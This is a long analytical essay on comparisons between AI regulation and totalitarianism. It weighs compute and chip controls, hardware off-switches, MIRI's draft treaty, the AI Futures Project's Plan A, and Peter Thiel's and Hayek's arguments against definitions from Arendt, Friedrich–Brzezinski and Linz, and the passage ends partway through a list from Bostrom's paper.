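# Comparisons to totalitarianism in the debate over AI regulation

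## What totalitarianism means and what a comparison to it claims

In the debate over how strictly governments should regulate artificial intelligence (AI), people on each side accuse the other of making tyranny more likely. Opponents of strict regulation say that a government cannot control AI without watching everyone who owns a powerful computer. Supporters say that unrestricted AI gives a government or a company means of control that earlier dictators lacked. In lectures in 2025, the investor Peter Thiel warned that fear of an AI catastrophe could lead people to accept a tyrannical world government. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in a 2026 essay that selling advanced AI chips to China would give its ruling party the tools for a totalitarian state.

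### Where the word comes from

Opponents of Benito Mussolini coined the word "totalitarian" in Italy in the 1920s, and his Fascists then adopted it with pride. Mussolini's formula, quoted in the political scientist Paul Brooker's *Non-Democratic Regimes*, was "everything in the State, nothing outside of the State, nothing against the State". In the 1950s scholars developed the idea into a theory, and they disagreed from the start about what the theory should include.

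The political theorist Hannah Arendt argued in *Ideology and Terror*, a chapter added to her book *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, that Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union were a new form of government, distinct from tyranny. A tyrant uses terror to frighten opponents, but totalitarian terror, in her account, continues after the opponents are gone, because the rulers believe they are carrying out a law of Nature or History that has already condemned certain races or classes. Since obedience protects nobody, even fear no longer helps people decide how to act. Ideology, which Arendt defined as "the logic of an idea", prepares people for this. Its believers deduce everything from one premise, such as the struggle between races, whatever experience shows.

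Arendt distinguished totalitarianism from tyranny by its reach into private life. Tyrants isolate people politically so that they cannot act together, but leave them their work, families and thoughts. Totalitarian rulers attack these too. She called the resulting condition loneliness, the experience of not belonging to the world at all, and thought the ideal subject of totalitarian rule was a person who could no longer tell fact from fiction.

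The political scientists Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski preferred a list. In the 1965 edition of their book *Totalitarian Dictatorship and Autocracy*, Friedrich and Brzezinski (1965), in *The Totalitarian Syndrome*, named six connected traits:

1. an elaborate ideology that covers everything and promises a final, perfect state of the world;
2. a single mass party, typically under one man;
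3. terror by the party or the secret police;
4. near-complete control of mass communication;
5. similar control of weapons of war;
6. central direction of the economy.

They thought four of the six had a technological side, so their definition makes totalitarianism partly a product of modern technology. Their account was also less absolute than Arendt's. According to Brooker, they allowed for "islands of separateness" such as churches and universities, and expected terror to decline once a generation had grown up conforming.

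Most dictatorships do not fit either account. The Spanish sociologist Juan Linz argued this in 1964, using Franco's Spain as his case, and called these regimes authoritarian. An authoritarian government tolerates limited pluralism, has a general outlook but no guiding ideology, seldom tries to mobilise the population, and rules within limits that are vague on paper but fairly predictable in practice. Authoritarian regimes are far more common than totalitarian ones. In *Modern Nondemocratic Regimes*, Linz and Stepan used a standard rating of political rights and civil liberties for 1978 to 1987 and found 125 countries that were not stable democracies. Only nine of them had the worst possible score in every year.

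Linz also disagreed with Arendt about terror. In *Further Reflections on Totalitarian and Authoritarian Regimes*, he explained that he had never made it part of the definition, because Cuba suggested to him that a regime could organise the whole of political and social life with far less killing than Stalin's. Historical research on Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, which Brooker summarises, then weakened the concept further by finding that control over "hearts and minds" had been far from total even there. Local Nazi leaders could make townspeople come to meetings and act enthusiastic, but both sides knew the enthusiasm was an act.

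Totalitarianism is therefore best understood by its aim. A totalitarian regime tries to control the whole of life, including private life and belief, and allows no independent institutions. An authoritarian regime allows no real political competition but leaves parts of private and social life alone. A surveillance state routinely monitors most of its population, whatever its form of government. Surveillance can grow even as a regime becomes less totalitarian. Linz and Stepan observe that after Stalin's death, when the communist regimes gave up their worst repression, security services such as East Germany's Stasi sometimes became more pervasive.

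Popular usage conflates these, in large part because of George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949). Orwell gave English "Big Brother", the "Thought Police" and the telescreen, a device in the home that both broadcasts propaganda and watches the viewer. Since then, many people have associated the word "totalitarian" with surveillance. The novel itself is closer to Arendt. Most of the working-class majority in Orwell's Oceania have no telescreen, because the Party does not think them worth watching, and the Party wants the hero to sincerely believe that two and two make five.

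The label also carries moral weight, and people have chosen it for that reason. Linz recalls that some of Franco's opponents never stopped calling his regime totalitarian, perhaps because the word gave their opposition more legitimacy, and that many felt "authoritarian" would let him off lightly.

### The vocabulary of AI policy

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, and it comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) reports that the amount used for the leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million over the 13 years to 2024. Compute controls are rules on who may make, buy, hold or use large amounts of it. They appeal to regulators because a big training run is hard to hide, since it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, and because a few companies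 dominate chip production. Data, algorithms and finished models are much harder to control because people can easily copy and share them, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out.

A frontier model is among the most capable AI models at a given time. Ability is hard to define in law, so lawmakers have instead used the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold ten times higher.

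Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights. Anyone with enough hardware can then run or alter the model, and the developer cannot take the weights back.

Under licensing, a company needs the government's permission to train or release a model. A reporting duty is lighter, since the company must tell the government what it is doing but doesn't have to wait for an answer.

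Export controls restrict what firms may sell abroad. In the AI debate, the phrase usually means US limits on selling China advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The US government introduced these limits in 2022 and has changed them several times since.

### Likeness, prediction and tool

People who compare something to totalitarianism can be claiming quite different things. Some make a likeness claim, which holds that a policy or technology already resembles totalitarian rule. For example, a critic might call a rule on chatbots' political answers the work of a thought police. This claim can be tested now by looking at the text of the rule, who enforces it, and what happens to those who break it. If the penalty is a fine on a company, and the company can appeal, the comparison with Orwell's police fails, though the rule may still be a bad one.

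Thiel's warning is a prediction claim that the policy will lead to totalitarian rule, though it does not resemble it now. Pointing out that today's rules are mild therefore does not answer it. A prediction needs a mechanism, and the usual one for compute controls begins with regulators overseeing a few giant data centres. As chips and training methods improve, smaller and smaller machines can produce the same dangerous ability, and regulators extend the rules until they reach computers in private hands. Heim and colleagues, who favour governing compute, accept the technical step in this argument, that scientific progress continually lowers the computing power any given ability requires. Extending the rules in response is a political choice, and legislators can refuse it.

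Chains of this kind also become less likely with each added step. Suppose a path to tyranny has four steps, and each has a 70 per cent chance of following from the one before. The whole path then has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent. That would be alarming for an outcome so bad, but it is far from "inevitable". A record of what governments did with comparable powers, including cases where they chose not to use them, would be better evidence than the story itself.

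Amodei's argument about chips is a tool claim, a claim that something would give a would-be tyrant an ability that tyrants have lacked. Such a claim can be true of a technology even in a perfectly free country, because it concerns what a ruler could do, not what any ruler is doing. Whoever makes it has to show that lacking this ability held tyrants back, that the technology supplies it, and that the tyrant could not easily get it elsewhere. It also matters whether the ruler's opponents gain as much from the technology.

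Regulation can also be a tool of authoritarian rule. Heim and colleagues warn that compute governance could "entrench authoritarian regimes" and help officials or companies abuse their power. Their warning deserves some weight because they support compute governance. But they don't estimate how likely this danger is, so their warning doesn't establish that it is greater than the danger the controls are meant to reduce.

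### When a similarity counts

The standard warning about such comparisons comes from the political philosopher Leo Strauss, who in *Natural Right and History* (1953) coined the phrase *reductio ad Hitlerum* for the mistake of thinking that a view is refuted because Hitler held it. Taken too broadly, the warning would rule out learning anything from the 1930s, so we need a way to tell which similarities matter. For example, Friedrich and Brzezinski's fifth trait of totalitarianism is a near-monopoly on weapons, but nearly every modern state keeps heavy weapons out of private hands, and this does not suggest that a democracy such as Denmark is becoming a dictatorship.

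Philosophers of science have studied reasoning by analogy in general. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), Paul Bartha's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that other planets might well have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. Mary Hesse, whose work in the 1960s shaped the modern discussion, would call these resemblances horizontal relations, because they run between the two things compared. She called the connections among the features of each thing vertical relations. Reid had many resemblances but little evidence that an orbit or a moon made the Earth habitable.

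Hesse required the vertical relations to be causal, and she rejected any analogy between things that differed in some essential respect. In her view, for example, the comparison of heat to a flowing fluid failed once physicists found that heat is not conserved. Bartha thinks she was on the right track but too strict, since what counts as essential depends on the conclusion one wants to draw. He proposes two tests instead. In the familiar case, there must be a clear connection between the shared features and the feature one expects to find in the new case. There must also be reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference preventing it.

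Nazi press law is a fair test of the comparison between AI licensing and totalitarianism. A law of October 1933 required German editors, from the following January, to be on an official register, which Joseph Goebbels's propaganda ministry oversaw and Jews could not join. AI licensing resembles this in requiring permission before something is published. But the register was an instrument of dictatorship because the regime could choose editors by race and opinion, with no independent body to stop it. An AI licence would share that feature if it depended on the model's answers about the president, even if the law called it a safety rule, but not if it depended on whether the model helps people make biological weapons and a court could review the decision.

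Bartha's point about what is essential explains much of why people talk past one another. The absence of terror is a critical difference that defeats the claim that an American agency resembles Stalin's state, but its absence today doesn't count against the claim that AI could read every private message for a secret police. Bartha also distinguishes analogies that make an idea probable from those that only make it worth investigating. Comparisons with the twentieth century usually show only that an idea is worth investigating, though speakers tend to present them as showing that it is probable.

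### Four questions for any comparison

Under these definitions, the first question in each case is whether a few firms or the whole population would be watched or constrained. Sastry and colleagues propose guardrails for compute controls that would exempt small-scale computing entirely, and such a scheme would be far from a surveillance state as long as the exemption lasted. But a small number of targets does not by itself make the comparison wrong, because a government that wants to control mass communication may need to pressure only a few owners.

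A comparison to totalitarianism depends partly on whether courts, the press and voters can contest the power. The room a regime leaves for independent groups was one of Linz's four criteria for distinguishing regimes, and Heim and colleagues ask for judicial review, whistleblower protection and public reports. Written guarantees alone are poor evidence that power can be contested. The Nazis never revoked the democratic Weimar constitution, as Arendt noted, and the Soviet government defied the constitution it had adopted in 1936.

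Arendt distinguished totalitarianism from other forms of rule by whether power reaches into people's beliefs and private lives, a test that applies to companies as much as to ministries. A limit on chip sales hardly affects what anyone thinks, but a decision about what an AI system tells its users might, whether an official or an executive makes it.

Lock-in is the term for a political order so entrenched that later generations cannot change it. Arendt believed that totalitarian rule carries "the germs of its own destruction", and Linz and Stepan describe how such rule weakened in the Soviet bloc. Five of the nine men in Stalin's Politburo in 1930 had disappeared or been shot by 1937, so once Stalin was dead the survivors had every reason to limit the next leader's powers. In 1989 the regimes in East Germany and Czechoslovakia fell quickly, partly because middle-ranking officials had come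 to doubt their right to shoot protesters. Because these regimes weakened when a leader died and when subordinates hesitated, much of the argument about AI and lock-in is about whether a future regime would still depend on people, who can die or hesitate.

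## Does controlling AI chips require a surveillance state?

The prediction that compute controls will spread from data centres to private computers rests on four steps:

1. Anyone with enough chips can build a dangerous AI.
2. A government that wants to prevent this must know who has large numbers of chips and what they do with them.
3. The number of chips that a given ability requires keeps falling.
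4. The government must therefore keep extending its tracking, until it covers the computers of ordinary people.

Supporters of strict controls agree that the number is falling, and some think monitoring home computers would be wrong even if it worked. They disagree with the critics about whether a government would ever have to do it.

### The case against chip controls

The AI researcher Julian Togelius made the broadest version of this argument in *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms* (2023). Training an AI model is mostly matrix multiplication, which any computer can do. Togelius argued that a law against one technique would only send researchers to another, because they have often reached similar results by very different methods. A limit on the size of models would fail if future systems consisted of many small ones. An effective law would therefore have to let some agency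 monitor what people do on their own laptops and phones, under a definition of AI that kept changing. Togelius wrote that the result "would make Stasi and Big Brother blush".

The answer depends largely on what counts as effective. A law meant to stop everyone from ever building dangerous AI might well have to cover every laptop, but one meant to delay it by ten years might not. Laptops can do the necessary calculations, but very slowly. Even a specialised AI chip, at 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would need about 7,900 years for a training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which the 2023 US executive order required a report. Laptops become a concern only if better methods cut the number of operations needed by a factor of many thousands.

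In *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism*, an article in his newsletter From the New World, Brian Chau attacked *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues. They argued that AI models can develop dangerous abilities unexpectedly, that developers struggle to keep a released model from doing harm, and that models spread quickly. They proposed safety standards for the most capable models, registration and reporting requirements for developers, and some means of enforcement, possibly licences. Chau thought this treated freedom as the problem, but he granted that the plan, which targeted AI and hardware companies, "at least doesn't include normal users".

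Chau's title overstates what he found in the paper. His more serious worry was that the government would next gain a hold over the companies and then deputise them to censor or attack individuals, as he believed it had done with social media. This could happen without anyone tracking a home computer, so the risk depends on what officials can demand in return for a licence, and the falling number of chips has no bearing on it.

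An adviser to the US government on its chip export controls has made a more technical objection. Uranium, which supporters of chip controls often cite as a precedent, has only two main uses in large quantities, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can monitor power stations without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips, like other computer chips, have countless uses. The adviser spent months looking for a technical way to block only the very risky uses while keeping the others private, and concluded that there was probably none. The adviser still supports some export controls and checks on buyers, but thinks that stricter controls bring a greater risk of a permanent authoritarian society, and that this risk may exceed the danger the controls avert.

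### From the factory to the off-switch

Chip controls would start at the factory, because very few companies can make advanced chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors in them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine essential to the process.

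The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put such controls at the centre of *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every mental task, until 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote part of the scenario, lists its chip rules in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, on Astral Codex Ten. Chip factories and the companies that buy the chips, such as Google, must register with the government and admit inspectors, and the buyers need permission to resell the chips. Data centres must also register and show that they can keep hackers out. Those that train AI must publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and be able to prove that they are running the code they claim to run. Eventually, software on the chips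 lets either the American or the Chinese government halt them at any time.

To find chips that companies already own, investigators would start with the giant data centres, which use as much electricity as a city, and trace the rest through sales records. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that investigators would find 98.5 per cent of the chips this way. A country that hid the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

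*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes one way to halt chips remotely. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits that stop it from running without a valid licence. The licence carries a digital signature that only the licensing authority can produce. The circuits also generate random numbers so that an owner cannot reuse an old licence. The thousands of independent circuits make the check hard to defeat by tampering with the chip.

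An off-switch like this can work without monitoring what the chip is doing, so the authority could stop a company's AI without reading any messages. But an authority that licenses each chip separately could refuse licenses to a newspaper or an opposition party. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, compared two kinds of switch in a comment that appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. A switch that shuts down everyone's chips, including those of the government that uses it, concentrates power much less than one that lets a government cut off its enemies and exempt itself. Plan A relies partly on a threat of the first kind, in which each country can destroy the other's computing power only by losing its own.

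Finding the chips is easier than checking what they do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says governments could start physical inspections immediately, whereas confirming a chip's location remotely would take special mechanisms on the chip. Training a model requires much more traffic between chips than running a finished one, so Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slow cables, which would let their owner run models but not train large ones. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how chips might also report how much computing a job used, or which training technique, without revealing the owner's secrets.

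These methods answer part of the adviser's objection. A regulator who only needs to know the size of training runs may be able to learn it without reading anyone's data. But the methods don't help distinguish harmful uses of a finished model from harmless ones, and Scher and colleagues admit they don't know how hard that would be. This is partly why they want to stop early. Once someone has trained a model that is dangerous merely to run, regulators would have to watch its users as well as its makers, so waiting would lead to more intrusive controls.

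### MIRI's treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders think that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Their draft treaty is much stricter than Plan A and would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 for its R1 model, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Developers could train existing models further, but only up to 10^23 operations. Runs below 10^22 would not need permission.

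The rule on owning chips comes closest to affecting ordinary people. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be housed in a registered, monitored building within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. An unregistered owner with 16 chips could reach 10^22 operations in about a week, but 10^24 would take two years. The threshold might change, however, and Scher and colleagues mention eight chips as a possible lower limit.

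Enforcement would require much police and intelligence work. Governments would examine sales records and electricity use, interview technicians, reward whistleblowers and run sting operations against illegal chip traders. They would also watch for people who buy single chips and combine them, though the draft would not require every sale to be registered. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime.

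### How fast the number of chips falls

Suppose a developer needs 10^26 operations to train a model. An H100 can perform nearly 10^15 operations a second at best, but real training runs achieve less, so this estimate uses 4 × 10^14. One chip then performs about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). The developer needs about 29,000 chips, which would have cost roughly $900 million at 2025 prices.

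Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better training methods cut the operations needed for a given ability threefold each year. The table also includes a sixfold reduction as a harder test for the controls.

| Years from the start | Chips needed, threefold gain each year | Chips needed, sixfold gain each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 9,600 | 4,800 |
| 2 | 3,200 | 800 |
| 3 | 1,070 | 134 |
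| 4 | 360 | 22 |
| 5 | 120 | 4 |

At the sixfold rate, 134 chips can do after three years what 29,000 did at the start, for about $4 million. Scher and colleagues think that governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. So within three years the developer goes from easy to find to hard to find, and after five years its cluster falls below the treaty's 16-chip line. Faster chips would shorten these times further. The critics are therefore right that a fixed limit on cluster size will not stay effective for long unless something slows the improvement.

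The owner of 134 chips in the third year is not necessarily as dangerous as the owner of 29,000 was at the beginning. Anyone who still has 29,000 chips can use the better methods too, and gets the equivalent of a run 216 times larger. The biggest clusters have also been growing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the leading cluster's hardware cost $7 billion in March 2025 and projects $200 billion for June 2030 if the trend continues. The largest companies and governments will therefore usually reach a dangerous ability first, possibly years before a small group does, which gives others time to prepare. For example, if a new model is good at finding flaws in software, its developer can help companies fix theirs before someone with 134 chips trains a similar model.

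This delay helps more against some dangers than others. Companies can often fix software within weeks, but making and distributing a vaccine takes much longer, and Scher and colleagues suggest that biological weapons may remain cheap to use and infeasibly hard to defend against. If so, the existence of a stronger AI elsewhere would help little. Each fall in the number of chips needed would put the weapon within reach of more people, and governments would come under pressure to extend the controls.

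MIRI and the AI Futures Project both see this problem but answer it differently. MIRI would try to stop the fall because, Scher and colleagues say, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and call doing so "certainly not morally desirable". They would ban the research that causes the fall, including work on more efficient training for general-purpose AI, on training spread over many small sites, and on better AI chips. States would have to keep people from funding, publishing or teaching prohibited work. Inspectors could interview researchers who had worked in the field, track where they were employed, and place auditors in some organisations.

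Restricting AI research instead of chips would mean watching scientists rather than the owners of home computers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Watching that many people does not make a surveillance state, but a ban on teaching an idea interferes with thought more directly than a register of chips does. The United States did something similar with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when private citizens produced it, and the country remained a democracy. But AI research has many more peaceful uses than weapons design, so the boundary of what to restrict would be harder to draw and officials would have more discretion.

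Alexander concedes that once a dangerous AI needs only the hardware of a university laboratory, neither country could trust the other to keep the deal, and that preventing this entirely could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions". Plan A relies mainly instead on finishing the necessary safety research within a decade or two, before the problem becomes urgent. It would also slow progress in algorithms, but it would have companies publish their research. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that researchers might then publish a method efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. Publication does make secret projects less useful, but it also helps anyone with a small cluster.

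### Medicines, banks and phones

Alexander argues that the rules for chips resemble those that already govern controlled medicines such as Xanax. In the United States, factories that make these drugs and pharmacies that sell them must register and submit to inspections. Pharmacists enter each sale in a database that doctors in the state can consult. Alexander, a psychiatrist, finds the paperwork and occasional shortages maddening for doctors and patients. But a month's supply of Xanax costs about $14, and few people would call the system a dystopia. He argues that AI chip factories should be easier to regulate because they are fewer and belong to larger companies.

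The comparison supports Alexander's main point that a free country can closely regulate a supply chain and stay free. It gives less support to the idea that such rules affect only factories, because the database contains ordinary patients' prescriptions. Alexander also mentions a worse precedent, the ban on cocaine, which led to unannounced police raids, street searches and violent cartels. Cocaine passes through many small illegal sellers, and police find them by searching people. Chip controls would resemble the rules on Xanax as long as dangerous training needs thousands of chips in one building. If 22 chips were enough, enforcement would become more like the war on drugs.

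Alexander also compares chip controls to banks' checks on their customers. Banks see nearly everyone's payments and report suspicious ones. He says US rules of January 2026 already require similar checks on buyers of some AI chips. If so, critics who ignored those rules are inconsistent when they call Plan A a dystopia. That inconsistency wouldn't make the existing checks harmless, though. One reader on Astral Codex Ten agreed that the United States already had extensive surveillance, but called it bad and wanted no more of it.

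Alexander reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers. Not even the Chinese government could organise that in secret. But the estimate assumes current methods. If efficiency improved sixfold a year for three years, training a model of the same ability would take less than 0.05 per cent of those devices. Plan A's limits on algorithmic progress therefore matter even to people who own only a phone.

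The plan does include one measure that would affect consumers. If production of consumer hardware were on course to double, which Alexander expects in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, governments might cap sales with tradable permits or require manufacturers to redesign chips so that they could not train AI. Some of Alexander's readers feared the redesign more than anything else in the plan, because it would put a lock on their own machines. Such a lock would restrict the whole population and take away real control over their own property, but it would not be surveillance, because it would not report on anyone.

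Alexander accepts three drawbacks. The chip industry, now regulated about as strictly as the average American industry, would be regulated more strictly than 95 per cent of them, although the estimates behind this figure vary widely and his own was only 75 per cent. Buyers of consumer hardware might pay a temporary tax. Companies could no longer train new open-weight models, which he calls a real cost.

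### Who reads the questions people ask

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, argues that a government could also build a surveillance state inside the data centres, without sending an inspector to anyone's home. Under the plan, inspectors could tap the optical cables in data centres and read AI activity as plain text. The AI Futures Project expects most of the economy to depend on AI, in which case the taps would expose business plans, political campaigns and private worries.

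Plan A includes zero data retention, a safeguard under which AI providers keep no record of what consumers ask. But according to the critique, the plan limits the computing power available on these terms to the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide. Another 100 million could run with a partial guarantee, and 100 billion with none. If all three limits were reached, about one-millionth of the total would be fully private. The plan also has elaborate measures to stop either country from abandoning the deal, but nothing similar for the privacy rule.

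One of the plan's authors replied that it would still work with far more private use, and asked whether surveillance would be any less likely in a race between a few companies and governments. The first point is more important, because it means the taps are a design choice that supporters of the chip rules can reject. The second also has some force, because AI companies already watch their users. In 2026, after a mass shooting in Canada, it emerged that OpenAI had banned the killer's account months earlier. About a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the police, Alexander recounts, and the company had decided against it.

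The uranium comparison fails here because a power station supplies a household without learning what its members are thinking about, while an AI provider receives every question they ask it. Ramez Naam, another critic in Mowshowitz's collection, thinks that Plan A violates at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments to the US Constitution, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. This is a strong objection to monitoring everyone's conversations but a weak one to inspectors counting chips in a warehouse. Mowshowitz replies that Naam compares the plan with an imaginary future in which AI advances at full speed and nothing goes badly wrong.

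Buterin thinks the two sides really disagree about AI itself. If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, the plan's critics are right, because the controls would be a heavy burden and prevent little. If superintelligence is likely by 2030, an unregulated race to build it also threatens freedom. Scher and colleagues likewise estimate that such a race could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. Buterin does not know which is true, and suggests that the two sides agree in advance on events that would trigger a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25 per cent. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement.

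### Mild and severe versions

The mildest proposals would require the largest developers to assess risks, seek approval and report how their data centres use compute. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines such a scheme, and *Frontier AI Regulation* outlines a similar one. These rules would cover a small number of companies, which can go to court and to the press. Officials would learn nothing about what individuals ask an AI, and a later legislature could repeal the law. Such a scheme does not resemble a surveillance state. As a prediction of how regulation could lead to tyranny, Chau's account is more plausible than Togelius's, because a licence gives officials something to bargain with and they would need to pressure only a few firms. Narrow licence conditions and independent courts would reduce that danger.

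Plan A would control few owners directly, but its taps could expose almost everyone who uses AI, so how it handles privacy matters more than its chip register. MIRI's treaty would register more owners, watch many thousands of researchers and limit what they may teach. It would also let the head of its technical body change the thresholds immediately for thirty days in response to a security risk, after which the American and Chinese governments would both have to agree to the change. An ordinary citizen who objected would have little influence over the decision. Neither regime would be totalitarian, because businesses, churches and political parties could remain independent, but each would give a government more opportunity for abuse than the mild rules would.

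A regime that monitored personal computers would be a surveillance state by definition, even in a democracy with honest courts. People write to their families and organise protests on the same computers that would train the AI, so officials could hardly monitor one activity without seeing the others. They could also use what they saw against anyone who tried to abolish the monitoring.

Neither MIRI nor the AI Futures Project proposes this, and governments could instead let the controls lapse if the number of chips fell far enough. For instance, the United States restricted strong encryption under its arms-export rules until 1996, and the policy ended without home inspections. A single case is weak evidence, and a government that feared extinction or a man-made plague would be under much more pressure than one that feared encrypted email.

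How long the controls last will affect that choice. Plan A aims to finish by about 2040. MIRI's treaty would last until the world had a reliable way to make superintelligence safe, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. The treaty's ban on research would have to hold all that time, because if research tripled efficiency each year, a single chip could do the work of the 29,000 in the example after a little over nine years.

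## Would AI controls lead to a world government?

Every scheme for limiting AI gives somebody the power to enforce the limits. Plan A gives it to the American and Chinese governments, and MIRI's treaty gives much of it to an international body. Some critics predict that an authority founded to prevent an AI catastrophe would grow into a world government, and that nobody could then stop it from becoming totalitarian. They worry more about this than about how many computers the authority would inspect.

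### Thiel and the promise of safety

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, is the best-known person making this prediction. He puts it in Christian terms, as a theory about the Antichrist, whom he imagines as the ruler of a single world state or the state itself. He lectured on the subject in San Francisco in 2025 and in Paris, Rome and Nashville in 2026, but he had already outlined the theory in an October 2024 interview, the Hoover Institution's *Part II Apocalypse Now Peter Thiel Ancient Prophecies and Modern Tech*.

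Thiel begins with two works of fiction from around 1900, by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov and the English priest Robert Hugh Benson. In both, a charismatic man takes over the world, and neither author explains how. Thiel thinks nuclear weapons provide the explanation. Since 1945 people have had reason to fear the end of the world, so a would-be ruler can win their consent by constantly talking about Armageddon and offering "peace and safety", a phrase from St Paul. To keep that promise, the ruler must stop everyone from building dangerous technology. For AI, Thiel says, this means monitoring "every keystroke everywhere". The resulting state would have no rival to check it, and nobody could move away from it. He also argues that a government that stops technology stops growth, and that people who fight over a fixed amount of wealth become nastier and drift towards autocracy.

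According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*, Thiel used the San Francisco lectures to call the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the climate activist Greta Thunberg and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky "legionnaires of the Antichrist". Tuddenham (2026) reported in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* that by autumn 2026 he was accusing Barack Obama and Pope Leo XIV of using the unpopularity of AI to make themselves popular. He may be right about their motives, but that would not be evidence that regulation leads to tyranny.

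Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, objects that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate Thiel's own businesses. This is a reason to check Thiel's argument carefully, but doesn't refute it. Lichtenberg also objects that nobody can discuss the details of a rule in good faith once its supporters are accused of serving the Antichrist. Thiel is less absolute in the Hoover interview. He says that AI and a world state are both real dangers, wants a path between them, and concedes that a world state might fail to control AI anyway. But he says people should worry far more about the world state because nobody does now. He is wrong about this, since Bostrom, one of the people he criticises, has written about the danger and in 2008 co-edited a book on global catastrophes with a chapter on totalitarianism.

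### Hayek's steps

Thiel cites scripture and Lord Acton. *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), by the economist Friedrich Hayek, makes the classic secular argument that well-meant control can become total. Hayek was writing about central economic planning.

Hayek observed that people may agree that the government should plan without agreeing on what the plan should favour. A parliament can't settle thousands of such choices by majority vote. Voters grow impatient with it and hand the job to experts, who need the freedom to decide case by case, so general rules give way to orders about particular firms and people. People need money and goods for almost everything they do, so whoever directs the economy ends up directing much of the rest of life. The planner also needs a large body of supporters who accept a single set of goals. Hayek thought that politicians could assemble one most easily by recruiting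 gullible people and stirring up hatred of an enemy, which favours unscrupulous politicians. The planner then needs propaganda to persuade everyone else.

Hayek did not think a slide into totalitarianism was inevitable, or that every regulation started one. He accepted bans on poisonous substances and limits on working hours, because such rules apply to everyone alike and leave people to pursue their own goals. He favoured an international federation, provided it could restrain governments but not plan their economies. A published limit on the size of AI training runs is much closer to a ban on a poison than to central economic planning.

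Plan A comes closer to what Hayek feared when it limits how much of the world's computing power may run under each level of privacy. If most of the economy depended on AI, an authority that decided which firms got computing power would have power over nearly everything those firms did.

Postwar Britain is a partial test of Hayek's argument that economic planning leads step by step to totalitarianism. The Labour government nationalised coal, railways and steel, and in 1947 it took the power to direct workers into particular jobs. It hardly used that power and dropped it in 1950. Britain had taken some of the steps Hayek warned about, but voters were still able to remove the government in the 1951 election.

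### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Critics often cite Bostrom's paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) as proof that people who worry about AI want a global police state. It compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Atomic bombs require uranium or plutonium that is very hard to produce, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery.

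His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, humanity will at some point gain abilities that make its devastation extremely likely, unless it leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He means a world with three features:

- governments cannot reliably prevent individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns;
- states cannot reliably solve problems that require all of them to cooperate;
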